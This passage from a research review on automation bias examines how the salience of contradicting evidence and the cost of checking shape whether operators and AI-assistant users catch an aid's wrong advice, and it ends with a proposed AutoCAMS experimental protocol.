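If *g* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.6, 30% of operators take in the reading. Superimposing the displays might raise *g* to 1, but *a* would rise only to 0.6, and 40% of operators would still miss a reading directly in front of them. Superimposing may even lower *t*, because overlapping images are harder to tell apart. Changing the reading's position mostly affects *g*, so to raise *t*, a designer has to make the reading stand out once operators are looking at it.

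This fits the life-support experiment. It is also compatible with Eisma and colleagues' finding about peripheral vision, since a moving pointer can attract a person's eyes without the person registering its value.

Putting related displays close together has no proven benefit either. *The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* describes an experiment in which eleven pilots tracked a target, monitored systems and acquired other targets. When the experimenters automated target acquisition, they moved its display close to the systems display, far from it, or to a neutral position. Automation improved the pilots' performance, but the close position did not give the expected advantage. Eleven pilots are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the experiment concerned general performance rather than whether pilots caught the automation's mistakes.

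Singh's and Duley's experiments tested how well people notice problems that automation has missed, so they bear on omission errors. In a commission error, the aid has just reported a fault, which gives the operator a reason to look at a particular gauge and an expectation of what it will show. Their results don't show whether a central gauge would help more in that situation, because the operator has a specific claim to test, or less, because the operator sees what the aid has led them to expect.

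### Faint cues in a simulated icing encounter

Contradictory information can also come from physical sensations. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, but they require roughly opposite responses. Pilots can tell them apart partly by feeling how the aircraft shakes and how the pressure on the controls changes.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots without an aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Inaccurate information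 was especially harmful on the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

Sarter and Schroeder did not vary the strength of the physical cues, so it is unclear whether pilots followed the wrong advice because the cues were faint. Pilots may have missed the cues, since a slight change in control pressure is easy to overlook beside a clear written command, especially during a busy approach. But they may also have felt the cues clearly and trusted the aid more, or not known what the cues meant, which would help explain why pilots did worse with unfamiliar icing.

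The experiment varied whether pilots used the autopilot. This resembles a change in salience, because a pilot whose hands are off the controls feels less of how the ice is affecting the aircraft. But the autopilot also reduces the pilot's workload and changes how the aircraft responds, so a difference between the two conditions could have several causes.

A direct test would give pilots the same wrong advice with either weak or strong shaking. Beforehand, other pilots flying without an aid would try to identify the icing from each version. If they identified it equally often but noticed the strong shaking sooner, the versions would differ in salience but not in how much information they gave. If they could identify the icing only from the strong shaking, the weak shaking would be more like missing information than faint information.

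### Explanations, sources and contradictions in AI answers

When an AI assistant gives a wrong answer, the evidence against it may be in the answer itself. Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied this in the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They wrote factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and kept twelve that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Each of 308 participants then answered eight of these questions with prepared advice from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

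Every participant saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without three links to sources. The first two columns of the table give the results. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show how accurate participants would be if they responded to Theta in the same way but it were wrong on half or a tenth of questions.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy if half of answers are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
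|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. The best format depends on how often the system is wrong. By these figures, sources alone would work better than sources with an explanation only if more than about 43% of the answers were wrong.

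The agreement rates overstate Theta's influence. In the pilot, fewer than half of the participants answered any given question correctly on their own, so many people in the main experiment would have given the wrong answer without any advice. This also explains why people in the main experiment agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare correct ones. A control group answering the same questions in the same session without an aid would have shown how much of the agreement Theta caused.

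Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. For example, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but its explanation gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation directly below contradicted the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

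An inconsistency between the aid's answer and its explanation isn't strictly contradictory information, because both come from the aid. They cannot both be right, and the reader still has to decide which to believe. But it would be odd to believe that skin contains more water than the lungs after reading those two figures, so many participants probably hadn't compared them.

The difference between 69.7% and 83.3% amounts to about 21 of the 155 times someone received an inconsistent explanation. In comments after the experiment, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. We would expect this if the people who noticed a contradiction usually acted on it and the others missed it, though some participants may have noticed without mentioning it.

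There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The inconsistencies arose by chance in three particular questions, which may have been easier to get right anyway. Kim and colleagues also suggest that inconsistent explanations led to less overreliance than no explanation, but people agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and about 73% of those that had none, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

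Sources seemed to help even when participants did not open them. Participants opened at least one source 26% of the time when sources were available. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no sources. Taken at face value, a little under half of the improvement came from people who opened nothing. Perhaps the list of links reminded them that the answer might need checking. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have differed in other ways, so this estimate is rough.

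People left 63% of the wrong answers uncorrected even when they had opened a source, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The experiment recorded clicks but not what people read, so they may have overlooked the relevant fact, failed to find it on a long page, or believed Theta over the source.

### Highlighting doubtful output

A designer can mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested this with people choosing between cars. In their first experiment, some participants used an ordinary search engine and others a tool that answered questions with a language model. When the model's information was reliable, the two groups made about equally accurate choices. When it was wrong, the participants using the tool relied on it too much.

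*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people with the language model worked faster, typed fewer but more complex queries, and were more satisfied with the search. Blanchard and colleagues point out that participants were more satisfied even when their decisions were less accurate, so an experimenter can't use satisfaction to judge whether people noticed the errors.

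In the second experiment, some participants saw information that might be incorrect highlighted in colours based on the model's confidence. They spotted incorrect information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions overall, while most other measures stayed about the same.

This is the most encouraging result on highlighting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of salience. The colours attracted the eye and also showed which statements the model was unsure of, much as the confidence displays discussed earlier did. It is also unclear whether people investigated the highlighted statements or just rejected them. Rejecting them would work only as long as most were wrong, and would also mean rejecting some correct information.

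To separate the two effects, an experimenter could add a group that gets the same confidence information in plain text below the answer, such as a note that the model is unsure of the car's cargo space. Any benefit of the note over no information would come from the information itself, and any further benefit of the colours would come mainly from salience. Some answers should contain unhighlighted errors, to show whether people stop checking the parts that look safe.

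Unlike making an error prominent, making its subject prominent can lead people to accept the error more often. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, with an AI assistant. Two out of three of its answers broke one of their stated requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These participants spent less time reviewing the answers than the others did and more often accepted them unchanged, including the wrong ones. They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about than an error elsewhere.

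If the questions had simply drawn attention to those parts, people should have found more of the errors there. People may instead have assumed that the assistant had understood them, especially since each of those paragraphs matched the preference they had just expressed. A person can think about where to live and read a paragraph about it without comparing the rent with the budget.

None of these features of AI answers changes salience alone, as the table shows.

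| Feature | What it adds besides salience |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons to believe the answer, whether or not it is correct |
| Sources | Contradictory information on request |
| Inconsistent explanation | Facts in the answer that conflict with its conclusion |
| Confidence highlighting | Information about which statements are doubtful |
| Questions about preferences | An answer tailored to the user |

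An experimenter could test salience alone by giving everyone Theta's inconsistent explanation about skin and lungs, with the two percentages in bold for half the readers. Both groups would see the same words and could reach them equally easily. Correct answers would also need figures in bold, or readers might learn that bold type means a mistake. If the bold figures led readers to reject the wrong answer more often, but not correct ones, the readers had needed help noticing evidence they already had.

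## Varying what it costs to check

Putting a figure in bold makes it easier to notice but no quicker to reach. In many jobs, the information that would expose an aid's mistake is behind a menu, in another room or in a long report. The effort needed to reach it is *C*, the cost of a check, in the checking rule. A check is worthwhile only when *C* is smaller than the average loss it prevents. To test whether people follow this rule, an experimenter has to raise *C* while keeping the contradictory information equally complete and noticeable.

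### Five kinds of cost

The table uses the nitrogen flow reading again. Each method of raising the cost can also change something else.

| Cost | Cheap and expensive versions | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The reading opens after one click or after four | Operators have more chances to click on the wrong thing |
| Delay | The reading appears at once or three seconds after the click | Operators may forget what they were testing |
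| Mental effort | The normal range is marked beside the flow, or operators have to remember it | Operators may misread the harder version |
| Money or points | Opening the reading is free or costs two points | Operators may take the charge as a hint not to check |
| Neglected work | A second task carries on during the check or freezes until it ends | Operators may feel more hurried |

The experimenter knows *C* exactly only when each check deducts a set number of points. Time can be converted into points if operators earn points at a steady rate on the second task. At 0.2 points a second, a check that freezes that task for ten seconds loses them 2 points. The conversion fails if they would have wasted those ten seconds anyway.

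Checking does not always delay the task. Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper on the life-support simulator describes an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, whose most automated aid carried out its repair after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Operators could not speed up the repair by skipping the check, and they spent more time checking than people with a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice had strong effects, but the comparison shows how a small procedural detail can change how much time a check adds to the task.

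Mental effort is the hardest cost to isolate. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Bailey and Scerbo had people monitor either gauges with marked danger zones or raw numbers whose critical values they had to remember. People were worse at monitoring the numbers. The numbers took more effort, but they also lowered *q*, the chance in the checking rule that a check reveals an error. An operator might therefore check less because checking is less useful, even if they don't mind the effort.

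A higher cost could also make people read more carefully. Suppose that when a reading is free, 90% of operators open it and 60% of those take it in, so 54% of all operators notice the contradiction. If opening it costs two points, perhaps only 60% open it but 90% of those take it in, so 54% still notice. An experimenter who counted only openings would report that the charge had made people complacent, even though just as many people knew the aid was wrong.

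### Small delays and imperfect memory

The best-known research on the effort needed to access information involved no automated aid. In *Soft Constraints in Interactive Behavior*, Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu (2004) asked people to program a simulated video recorder. Some could see the details of the television show throughout. Others had to move the mouse and click on a grey box to uncover each detail. A third group memorised the details before they began.

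Gray and Fu found that people relied on memory even when looking took only slightly more effort, and even though this led to more errors. They argue that people usually choose, without deliberating, the quickest way to get the next piece of information, and that time spent remembering counts the same as time spent moving the eyes or the hand. If recalling a start time takes half a second and uncovering it takes a full second, people will tend to recall it, even though they may then enter the wrong time.

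Later experiments by Gray and other colleagues, published in 2006, support this explanation. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks that they had to uncover to see. When uncovering it took longer, they looked at it less often and memorised more each time.

An operator who relies on memory may be using an out-of-date reading. In the life-support simulator, a reading disappears ten seconds after the operator opens it. Suppose an operator saw a standard nitrogen flow shortly before the alarm, and the aid then reports a fault that would leave the flow unchanged. The operator may recall the earlier value and confirm the diagnosis without looking again, but even an accurate memory of that value can't show whether the flow has changed since.

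Memories of old readings may also explain some of the false reports in the follow-up experiment, where three students had opened the nitrogen flow reading, which was low, but said it was standard. To test this, an experimenter could vary the flow's normal level slightly before each fault. Operators who report the level from just before the alarm are probably remembering an old reading, while those who report the level that the aid's diagnosis implies are more likely to be filling a gap in their memory.

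Gray and Fu's participants chose between looking and remembering. An operator with an aid can also accept the aid's message, which is already on the screen and takes almost no effort to use. Experiments with aids have had mixed results on whether the effort of checking discourages it, though with such an easy alternative we might expect even a little effort to do so.

### Simple and complex faults

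In their first experiment with the life-support simulator, Manzey and colleagues compared faults that took different amounts of work to check. The table gives the average share of the necessary steps that people with an aid completed while its diagnoses were correct. The last column roughly estimates how often they would complete the whole check if they skipped each step independently.

| Type of fault | Necessary steps | Share of steps completed | Complete checks, if steps are independent |
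|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 readings | 97.6% | 95% |
| Medium | 3 or 4 readings | 93.1% | 75% to 81% |
| Complex | 2 readings and 2 control actions | 91.1% | 69% |

A person who completes 91% of the steps may often leave a check unfinished, so the differences may matter more than they appear to in the middle column. The real share of complete checks was probably higher than the figures in the last column, because someone who skips one step is likely to skip others on the same fault.

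For simple and medium faults, how thoroughly people checked did not depend on how much the aid did. For complex faults, people whose aid also carried out the repairs completed fewer of the checking steps than the others. Most of them opened the necessary readings but left out the control actions. Manzey and colleagues point out that this group never had to carry out such actions after ordering a repair, and suggest that the habit spread to their checking. The actions may also have taken them more effort because they lacked practice.

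The number of steps that checking takes could explain the difference between simple and medium faults, but it doesn't set complex faults apart, because a complex fault requires four steps, no more than some medium faults. Complex faults differ in the kind of step they require. A control action takes more thought than a click, and it counted as completed only if the operator performed it correctly. Some of the missing steps may therefore have been failed attempts rather than steps that people chose to skip.

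The faults also differed in their symptoms, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of steps from that of mental difficulty. An experimenter could separate them by using the same fault throughout. Half the operators would open each reading with one click and half with three, and the normal range would be marked for some operators in each group. If extra clicks reduced checking even when the range was marked, the number of steps would have an effect separate from that of mental difficulty.

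The percentages also measure checking rather than errors, since they come from correct diagnoses. The group that checked least on complex faults made no more commission errors than the other groups when given the wrong diagnosis, although with groups of 14 the study could easily have missed a difference.

### Longer checks and busier operators

The last two of the 2014 alarm experiments made checking take more effort without changing what a check revealed. In the third experiment, 60 students had to examine a container's pressure as well as its temperature. This added three actions and another two-second wait, so a check took about 14 seconds instead of eight.

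Manzey and colleagues conclude that the effort of checking did not affect people's readiness to check alarms instead of ignoring them. Checking was still the most common response when 10% to 70% of alarms were true, and only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. But students did check slightly fewer alarms and clearly fewer green lights than in the second experiment, where checking took less effort. The reduction was similar at every level of alarm reliability, so the overall pattern looked the same.

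The difference matters for automation bias because failing to check a green light can lead to an omission error, and failing to check an alarm can lead to a commission error. The longer check seems to have discouraged students more from looking for problems the system missed than from testing problems it reported.

In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had a third task, which was to replace coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. The procedure for checking an alarm was apparently the original, shorter one.

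This time behaviour changed a great deal. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time followed most of them without checking. Checking was the most common response only in the 30% and 50% groups. Students whose green lights were right 93% of the time checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

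With the 70% alarms, the change must have produced more commission errors, since three in ten of those alarms were false.

The obvious explanation is that a third task raised the cost of each check, because students could gain more by spending the time on their other tasks. We can estimate that cost from what they earned on those tasks during a block of about 13 minutes.

| Experiment | Length of a check | Points from other tasks per block | Estimated cost of a check |
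|---|---|---|---|
| Second: short check | 8 seconds | 92 | 0.9 points |
| Third: long check | 14 seconds | 88 | 1.6 points |
| Fourth: short check, third task | 8 seconds | 163 | 1.7 points |

These figures are slightly low because students earned the points in a block that also included time spent checking. Even so, the long check and the third task seem to have increased the points lost to checking by about the same amount. With the effect of alarm reliability set aside, however, the third task accounted for about 13% of the variation in how often students checked alarms, and the longer check for about 3%.

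Lost points therefore don't explain why workload mattered more. A student halfway through a sequence of valves has to remember where they are, and may lose their place if they turn to an alarm. The third task also affected students all the time, whereas the extra six seconds affected them only after they had begun a check. In the terms used above, the third task raised both the cost in neglected work and the mental effort.

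The longer check may also have reduced students' scores less than it seems to. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed an average of 74.7 chemical orders per block in the first experiment, where they could not check, and 60.5 in the second, where they could. The difference is worth about 21 points. Students in the second experiment received about 47 alarms per block and checked most of them, so they lost perhaps half a point per check. They may have made some checks during the three-second pause after each order.

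If a short check cost half a point, a long one cost about 0.9. By the checking rule, a check was worth 1.2 points when 30% or 70% of alarms were true, and 2 points when 50% were. Students maximising their points would therefore have kept checking in all three groups, which is roughly what happened. If a long check instead cost 1.6 points, the higher estimate in the table, students in the 30% and 70% groups would have had a good reason to stop. Whether the third experiment shows that people ignore costs depends on which estimate is more accurate, and nobody set the cost directly.

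The experiments also tested different people, and Manzey and colleagues did not randomly assign them to a long check, a short check or a third task. The second experiment had two main blocks, while the third and fourth had one each. These differences are minor compared with the workload effect, but they could account for some of the much smaller effect of the longer check.

### Graded alarms when checks are expensive

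If checking takes a lot of time or effort, operators should save it for the cases where it will do the most good. The graded warnings of a likelihood alarm system are meant to help them choose those cases. These warnings have improved operators' decisions when they cannot check at all, and should also become more useful as checking takes more time or effort.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (2015), Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey gave people several tasks and let them check the alarms. Raising the cost of checking did not give graded alarms any advantage over simple on-off ones. In their other study, changing the proportions of the different warnings did not affect performance either.

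Graded warnings may have shown no benefit because people did not need the grades. In the third alarm experiment, students kept checking most alarms even when a check took 14 seconds, and someone who checks everything gains nothing from being told what to check. If so, graded warnings might help only when checking is demanding enough to make people skip some checks. This result therefore doesn't establish that graded warnings are useless when checking is demanding.

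### Complexity and interruptions in prescribing

Lyell and colleagues studied 120 medical students who used a simulated computer system to prescribe medicines. In each of nine scenarios, a student read a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three of the scenarios, the system gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and wrongly warned against a safe one. Leaving out the safe medicine was a commission error.

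The contradictory information was complete and easy to reach. Each alert gave direct access to a standard drug reference, and students were told to check it and to believe it over the alert if the two disagreed.

Six of the nine scenarios were simple, with six pieces of information and three medicines to prescribe. The other three had 17 pieces of information and eight medicines. Half of the simple scenarios also included an interruption, in which students had to find and remember three figures and calculate a dose.

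| Scenario | Left out the safe medicine without alerts | Left it out after a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 12.5% | 64.2% |

The false alerts had a very large effect, but neither complexity nor interruptions increased the number of students who followed them. The five-point drop in errors in complex scenarios could easily be due to chance. The reported significance test implies that the true effect of complexity is plausibly between about 15 points fewer errors and 5 points more, so a large increase is unlikely.

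Lyell and colleagues suggest that the difference in complexity was too small. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 46% of simple scenarios and 48% of complex ones, so the complex ones don't seem to have been much harder. They also suggest that interruptions did little harm because the half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen to remind students what they had been doing.

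Another reason not to expect more commission errors in the complex scenarios is that the five extra medicines hardly changed the work needed to check an alert. The alert named one medicine and gave a reason for avoiding it, so a student could test the claim by looking up that medicine. The extra medicines should have had more effect on omission errors, since a student looking for an unannounced danger had to examine eight medicines instead of three. But omission errors did not rise either. After wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of simple scenarios and 75% of complex ones.

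Students were interrupted only while viewing drug information in the reference, so the 116 of 120 who were interrupted in the scenario with wrong alerts must have opened it at least once. Of those 116, 69 still left out the safe medicine. They may have looked up a different medicine, or read the right entry and misjudged it, but the effort of opening the reference does not seem to have stopped them.

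David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2017 review found automation bias in some studies where people had only one task, but not in others. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the difference depends on how complex it is to verify the aid, and that complexity adds up across tasks that people do at the same time. The fourth alarm experiment fits this proposal well. The prescribing experiment is a poor test of the proposal because it varied the complexity of the scenario much more than the complexity of verifying the alert.

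### The effort of checking an AI system's answer

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) more directly varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answer in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some also received an explanation, such as the system's proposed route through the maze.

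Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. In their maze task, people without an explanation can check the AI's answer only by solving the maze themselves, which is easy in a small maze and laborious in a large one. A route drawn on the maze can make checking easier, because following a route takes less work than finding one. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and do little otherwise.

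The results supported the prediction. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the amount of money at stake all affected how often people followed wrong answers. This may also explain why Theta's explanations in the question-answering experiment made people agree more often with wrong answers. Unless a paragraph about the population of Brazil contradicts itself, a reader cannot test it by reading it more closely, so it gives reasons to believe the answer without making the answer easier to check.

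The researchers in the fifth study adapted cognitive effort discounting, a method for measuring mental effort in which people choose between a demanding task for more money and an easier one for less. The experimenter adjusts the amounts until a person has no preference. If someone will accept at most 20 cents less to avoid a particular kind of check, avoiding that effort is worth about 20 cents to them, and the experimenter can use that amount as *C* in the checking rule.

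People differ widely in how much they check, even when checking takes little effort for everyone. In the chatbot experiment with the browser extension, a "Web Search" button below each answer opened search results for the question in a new tab. Yazan and colleagues first used a different search engine for the button, but people in a pilot study ignored it and went to Google, so the researchers switched to Google to save participants the trouble. In the main experiment, some participants never looked beyond AI systems, while others did so for every question.

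Whether participants checked depended mainly on the person. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other pages, and those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. Checking took a single click, yet some participants checked everything and others never checked. Yazan and colleagues did not vary the effort that checking required, so their results don't show that effort is unimportant.

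The money at stake gave participants little reason to check. The bonus was £0.10 per question, about 29 seconds' pay at the study's basic rate of £12.50 an hour. Opening a search page and reading a few results could easily take longer. The people who checked every time must have cared about something besides money, such as getting the answer right or doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

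People can also check less when checking has not become any harder. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, some people answered the assistant's questions about their preferences, which did not make its answers any harder to check. These people spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing an answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They opened sources for 37% of answers, compared with 46%, though this difference could be due to chance. A fall in checking is therefore not evidence that checking has become harder, because people may instead expect it to reveal less.

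### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the range of costs researchers chose. Suppose an aid is wrong 10% of the time, a check reveals 90% of its errors, and following wrong advice loses 40 points. A check is then worth 3.6 points. Someone who maximises points will check whether it costs 1 point or 2, so an experimenter who compares those costs will find no effect. If the costs are 3 and 5 points, which fall on either side of 3.6, the same person will always check at the lower cost and never at the higher one.

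Real participants stop checking more gradually, because they don't know exactly how often the aid is wrong and some dislike errors more than others. The experimenter should still calculate the turning point in advance and choose at least one price well below it, one near it and one well above it. People who keep checking at a price far above the turning point are checking too much, and if they stop at a price far below it, the price is deterring them more than it should.

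Incentives differed too. The students in the life-support experiments received €70 for taking part, and the medical students received two cinema vouchers. Neither group would lose money by following wrong advice, and both were told to check, so their checking may have depended more on obedience than on cost. In the alarm experiments, points affected pay, but a wrong decision lost participants only two points. Higher stakes make a check worth more, so the same rise in cost should discourage fewer people. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results suggest that money matters, but most of the other experiments cannot show how much.

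Workload is harder to interpret because it changes more than the cost of checking. A busy operator loses more by checking, but may also fail to notice the alarm, forget to check, or read the gauge too quickly to take it in. An experimenter could separate the cost from these other effects by comparing two groups who lose 2 points for each check. One group would have no other work and would lose the points directly. The other would have a second task that froze during each check, losing them 2 points in earnings. If both groups checked equally often, the lost points would be enough to explain their behaviour. If the busy group checked less often, the second task would be reducing checking in some way other than through the lost points.

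The experimenter should also ask both groups what the reading showed. If the two groups open it equally often, but fewer of the busy operators can report a low nitrogen flow, then workload would be causing people to open the reading without taking in what it shows. Making the reading easier to open would not solve that problem.

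## Putting the three variables into one experiment

An operator who never opens a reading needs a different remedy from one who opens it and misses what it shows. To find out which remedy is needed, an experimenter has to vary salience and access cost in one experiment and record how each person came to follow the wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues recorded this in AutoCAMS but did not vary the display. The 2014 alarm experiments made some checks longer than others, but the readings were so clear that anyone who looked at them would see the answer.

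The protocol below uses a shortened version of AutoCAMS. Its delays and payoffs are suggestions, which an experimenter should adjust after a pilot study.

### One wrong diagnosis per person

Each person can meet a first failure only once, so experimenters can't gain precision by repeating that measurement on the same person. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, 44 students had never seen the aid fail before the critical wrong diagnosis, and nine followed it (20.5%). Another 44 had seen one failure at the start of the session, and only two followed the wrong diagnosis (4.5%). With so few errors, the size of the difference is uncertain (an exact test gives p = 0.049), but an experimenter who mixed the two kinds of operator could easily mistake the difference for an effect of the display.

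Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that people respond worst to the first failure because they do not expect it at all. Afterwards they are likely to think the aid less reliable and to follow it less readily. If each person received 20 wrong diagnoses, the last 19 would therefore reach someone who was already wary of the aid.

Once people have seen the aid fail, a long run of correct diagnoses doesn't seem to make them unsuspecting again. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered, but they kept checking more than the others all session. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers, hypothesizes that monitoring jumps when automation fails and slowly declines once it works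 again. That decline may happen over weeks of use, but an experimenter can't rely on it within an afternoon.

The run of correct diagnoses before the first failure can be fairly short. Of the students with no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, and three of 22 when it came after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think a longer run produces more errors. In this protocol the wrong diagnosis comes at a random position from eighth to twelfth, so that past participants cannot tell their friends when to expect it.

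The aid should fail by giving a wrong diagnosis rather than none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared these two failures in a process-control simulation. After several trials with a perfect aid, one group received wrong advice and another received none, while a control group never had an aid. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. Each aided group met only one unexpected failure, which avoided a flaw in earlier research, where people had more reason to expect one kind of failure than the other.

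People who lost the aid could still diagnose faults fairly well, so wrong advice did more harm than losing the aid. This doesn't show that people given wrong advice discounted the instruments. An operator can usually see that a diagnosis is missing and start looking for the cause, but a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one.

When the automation gives wrong guidance, nothing else should fail on the same trial. Wickens describes an experiment in which people moved a simulated robot arm. The guidance was correct on six trials but directed the arm towards a table on the seventh. The warning that the arm was close to a hazard also failed on that trial. This removed one source of contradictory information, so some collisions may have happened because operators had less information to check the guidance against.

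### The task and the six groups

Operators supervise the gas supply of a space capsule. About every two minutes an alarm sounds and the aid displays a diagnosis, which the operator has 30 seconds to accept or reject. In the critical fault, a blocked valve keeps the nitrogen flow far below its standard rate, but the aid diagnoses a defective pressure sensor, which would leave the flow unchanged. The flow reading alone is enough to show that the diagnosis is wrong. As a second task, operators keep a cursor on a moving target throughout the session.

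One click opens a panel with four dials: nitrogen flow, oxygen flow, oxygen tank level and cabin temperature. The panel closes after ten seconds. Because all the dials are on one panel, operators make one decision per diagnosis about whether to check it, and checking has a single cost.

| Group | People | Nitrogen flow | Pulsing frame | Wait for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High salience, free | 70 | Shown | Nitrogen flow | None |
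| Low salience, free | 70 | Shown | Oxygen flow | None |
| High salience, costly | 70 | Shown | Nitrogen flow | 8 seconds |
| Low salience, costly | 70 | Shown | Oxygen flow | 8 seconds |
| No information | 60 | Blank | Oxygen flow | None |
| No aid | 40 | Shown | Nitrogen flow for half, oxygen flow for half | None |

The frame stays on the same dial all session. It appears only when the panel is open, so it cannot attract operators to a closed panel. During the eight-second wait, the tracking task freezes and the diagnosis stays on the screen, so operators have nothing to remember. Because tracking resumes when the panel opens, reading the dials competes with tracking in every group.

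The test of availability compares the "no information" group with the "low salience, free" group, because their screens differ only in whether the nitrogen dial works. The group without an aid sees the alarm and the panel and chooses the fault from a menu. If nearly all of them choose correctly, the panel gives enough information to identify the fault, and people can read it whichever dial the frame is on.

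Another experiment in Wickens's talk comes close to the availability comparison. It tested 48 people with experience of air traffic control. Their aid worked perfectly for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, while the others had only the usual view from above. The altitude display greatly reduced the harm from the first failure. People without it had little information about altitude, so some of their errors belong with a no-information baseline and are not automation bias. With 24 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, such as a fall in errors from 43% to 8%.

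### Points, and what a rational checker would do

Operators earn half a point for each second they keep their tracking within a limit, which is lenient enough that trained operators almost always meet it. They earn nothing during the eight-second wait for a check, so they lose 4 points each time they check. They lose 100 points for accepting a wrong diagnosis (a commission error) and 40 for rejecting a correct one. At 50 points to the euro, a check costs 8 cents and a commission error costs €2.

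The aid gets about one diagnosis in ten wrong. Suppose opening the panel reveals 90% of wrong diagnoses when the frame is on the nitrogen flow and 65% when it is not. The checking rule then gives the following values.

| Group | Worth of a check | Cost | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High salience, free | 9 points | 0 | Always check |
| Low salience, free | 6.5 points | 0 | Always check |
| High salience, costly | 9 points | 4 | Always check |
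| Low salience, costly | 6.5 points | 4 | Always check |
| No information | 0 | 0 | Checking gains nothing |

A rational operator opens the panel every time in all four main groups and follows the aid in the "no information" group. At a cost of 4 points, checking raises the expected score if it reveals more than 40% of wrong diagnoses. That threshold rises to about 47% if operators also misread the panel and reject 2% of correct diagnoses. Checking is still worthwhile for someone who ignores what the experimenter says about the aid and relies on experience, because the chance of an error under Laplace's rule is 11% after seven correct diagnoses in a row and 8% after eleven.

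These payoffs deal with Moray's objection that people may have good reasons not to check. Skipping a check loses points on average, so the experimenter can call it too little checking without assuming that people have a duty to check. If the wait were 20 seconds, or 10 points, following the aid unchecked would be the best policy in every costly group, and errors in those groups would be weak evidence of inattention.

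The wait may be too short to deter many people. If nearly everyone in the pilot waits for the panel, the experimenter can lengthen the wait to 12 seconds. Participants would then lose 6 points by waiting, but checking would still be barely worthwhile. A rational checker would still open the panel every time, so any fall in checking would mean the wait deters people more than the lost points justify.

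### Training, instructions and exclusions

Each student in the first AutoCAMS experiment took part in two sessions of four and a half hours each. At that rate, 380 people would need 3,420 hours. This protocol uses four faults instead of nine, and operators should be able to learn them in about an hour. They then have to diagnose nine of ten practice faults correctly without the aid.

After the test, the computer assigns people to groups, and each person practises with their group's version of the display. The aid makes no mistakes during practice, so that its first wrong diagnosis comes in the main experiment.

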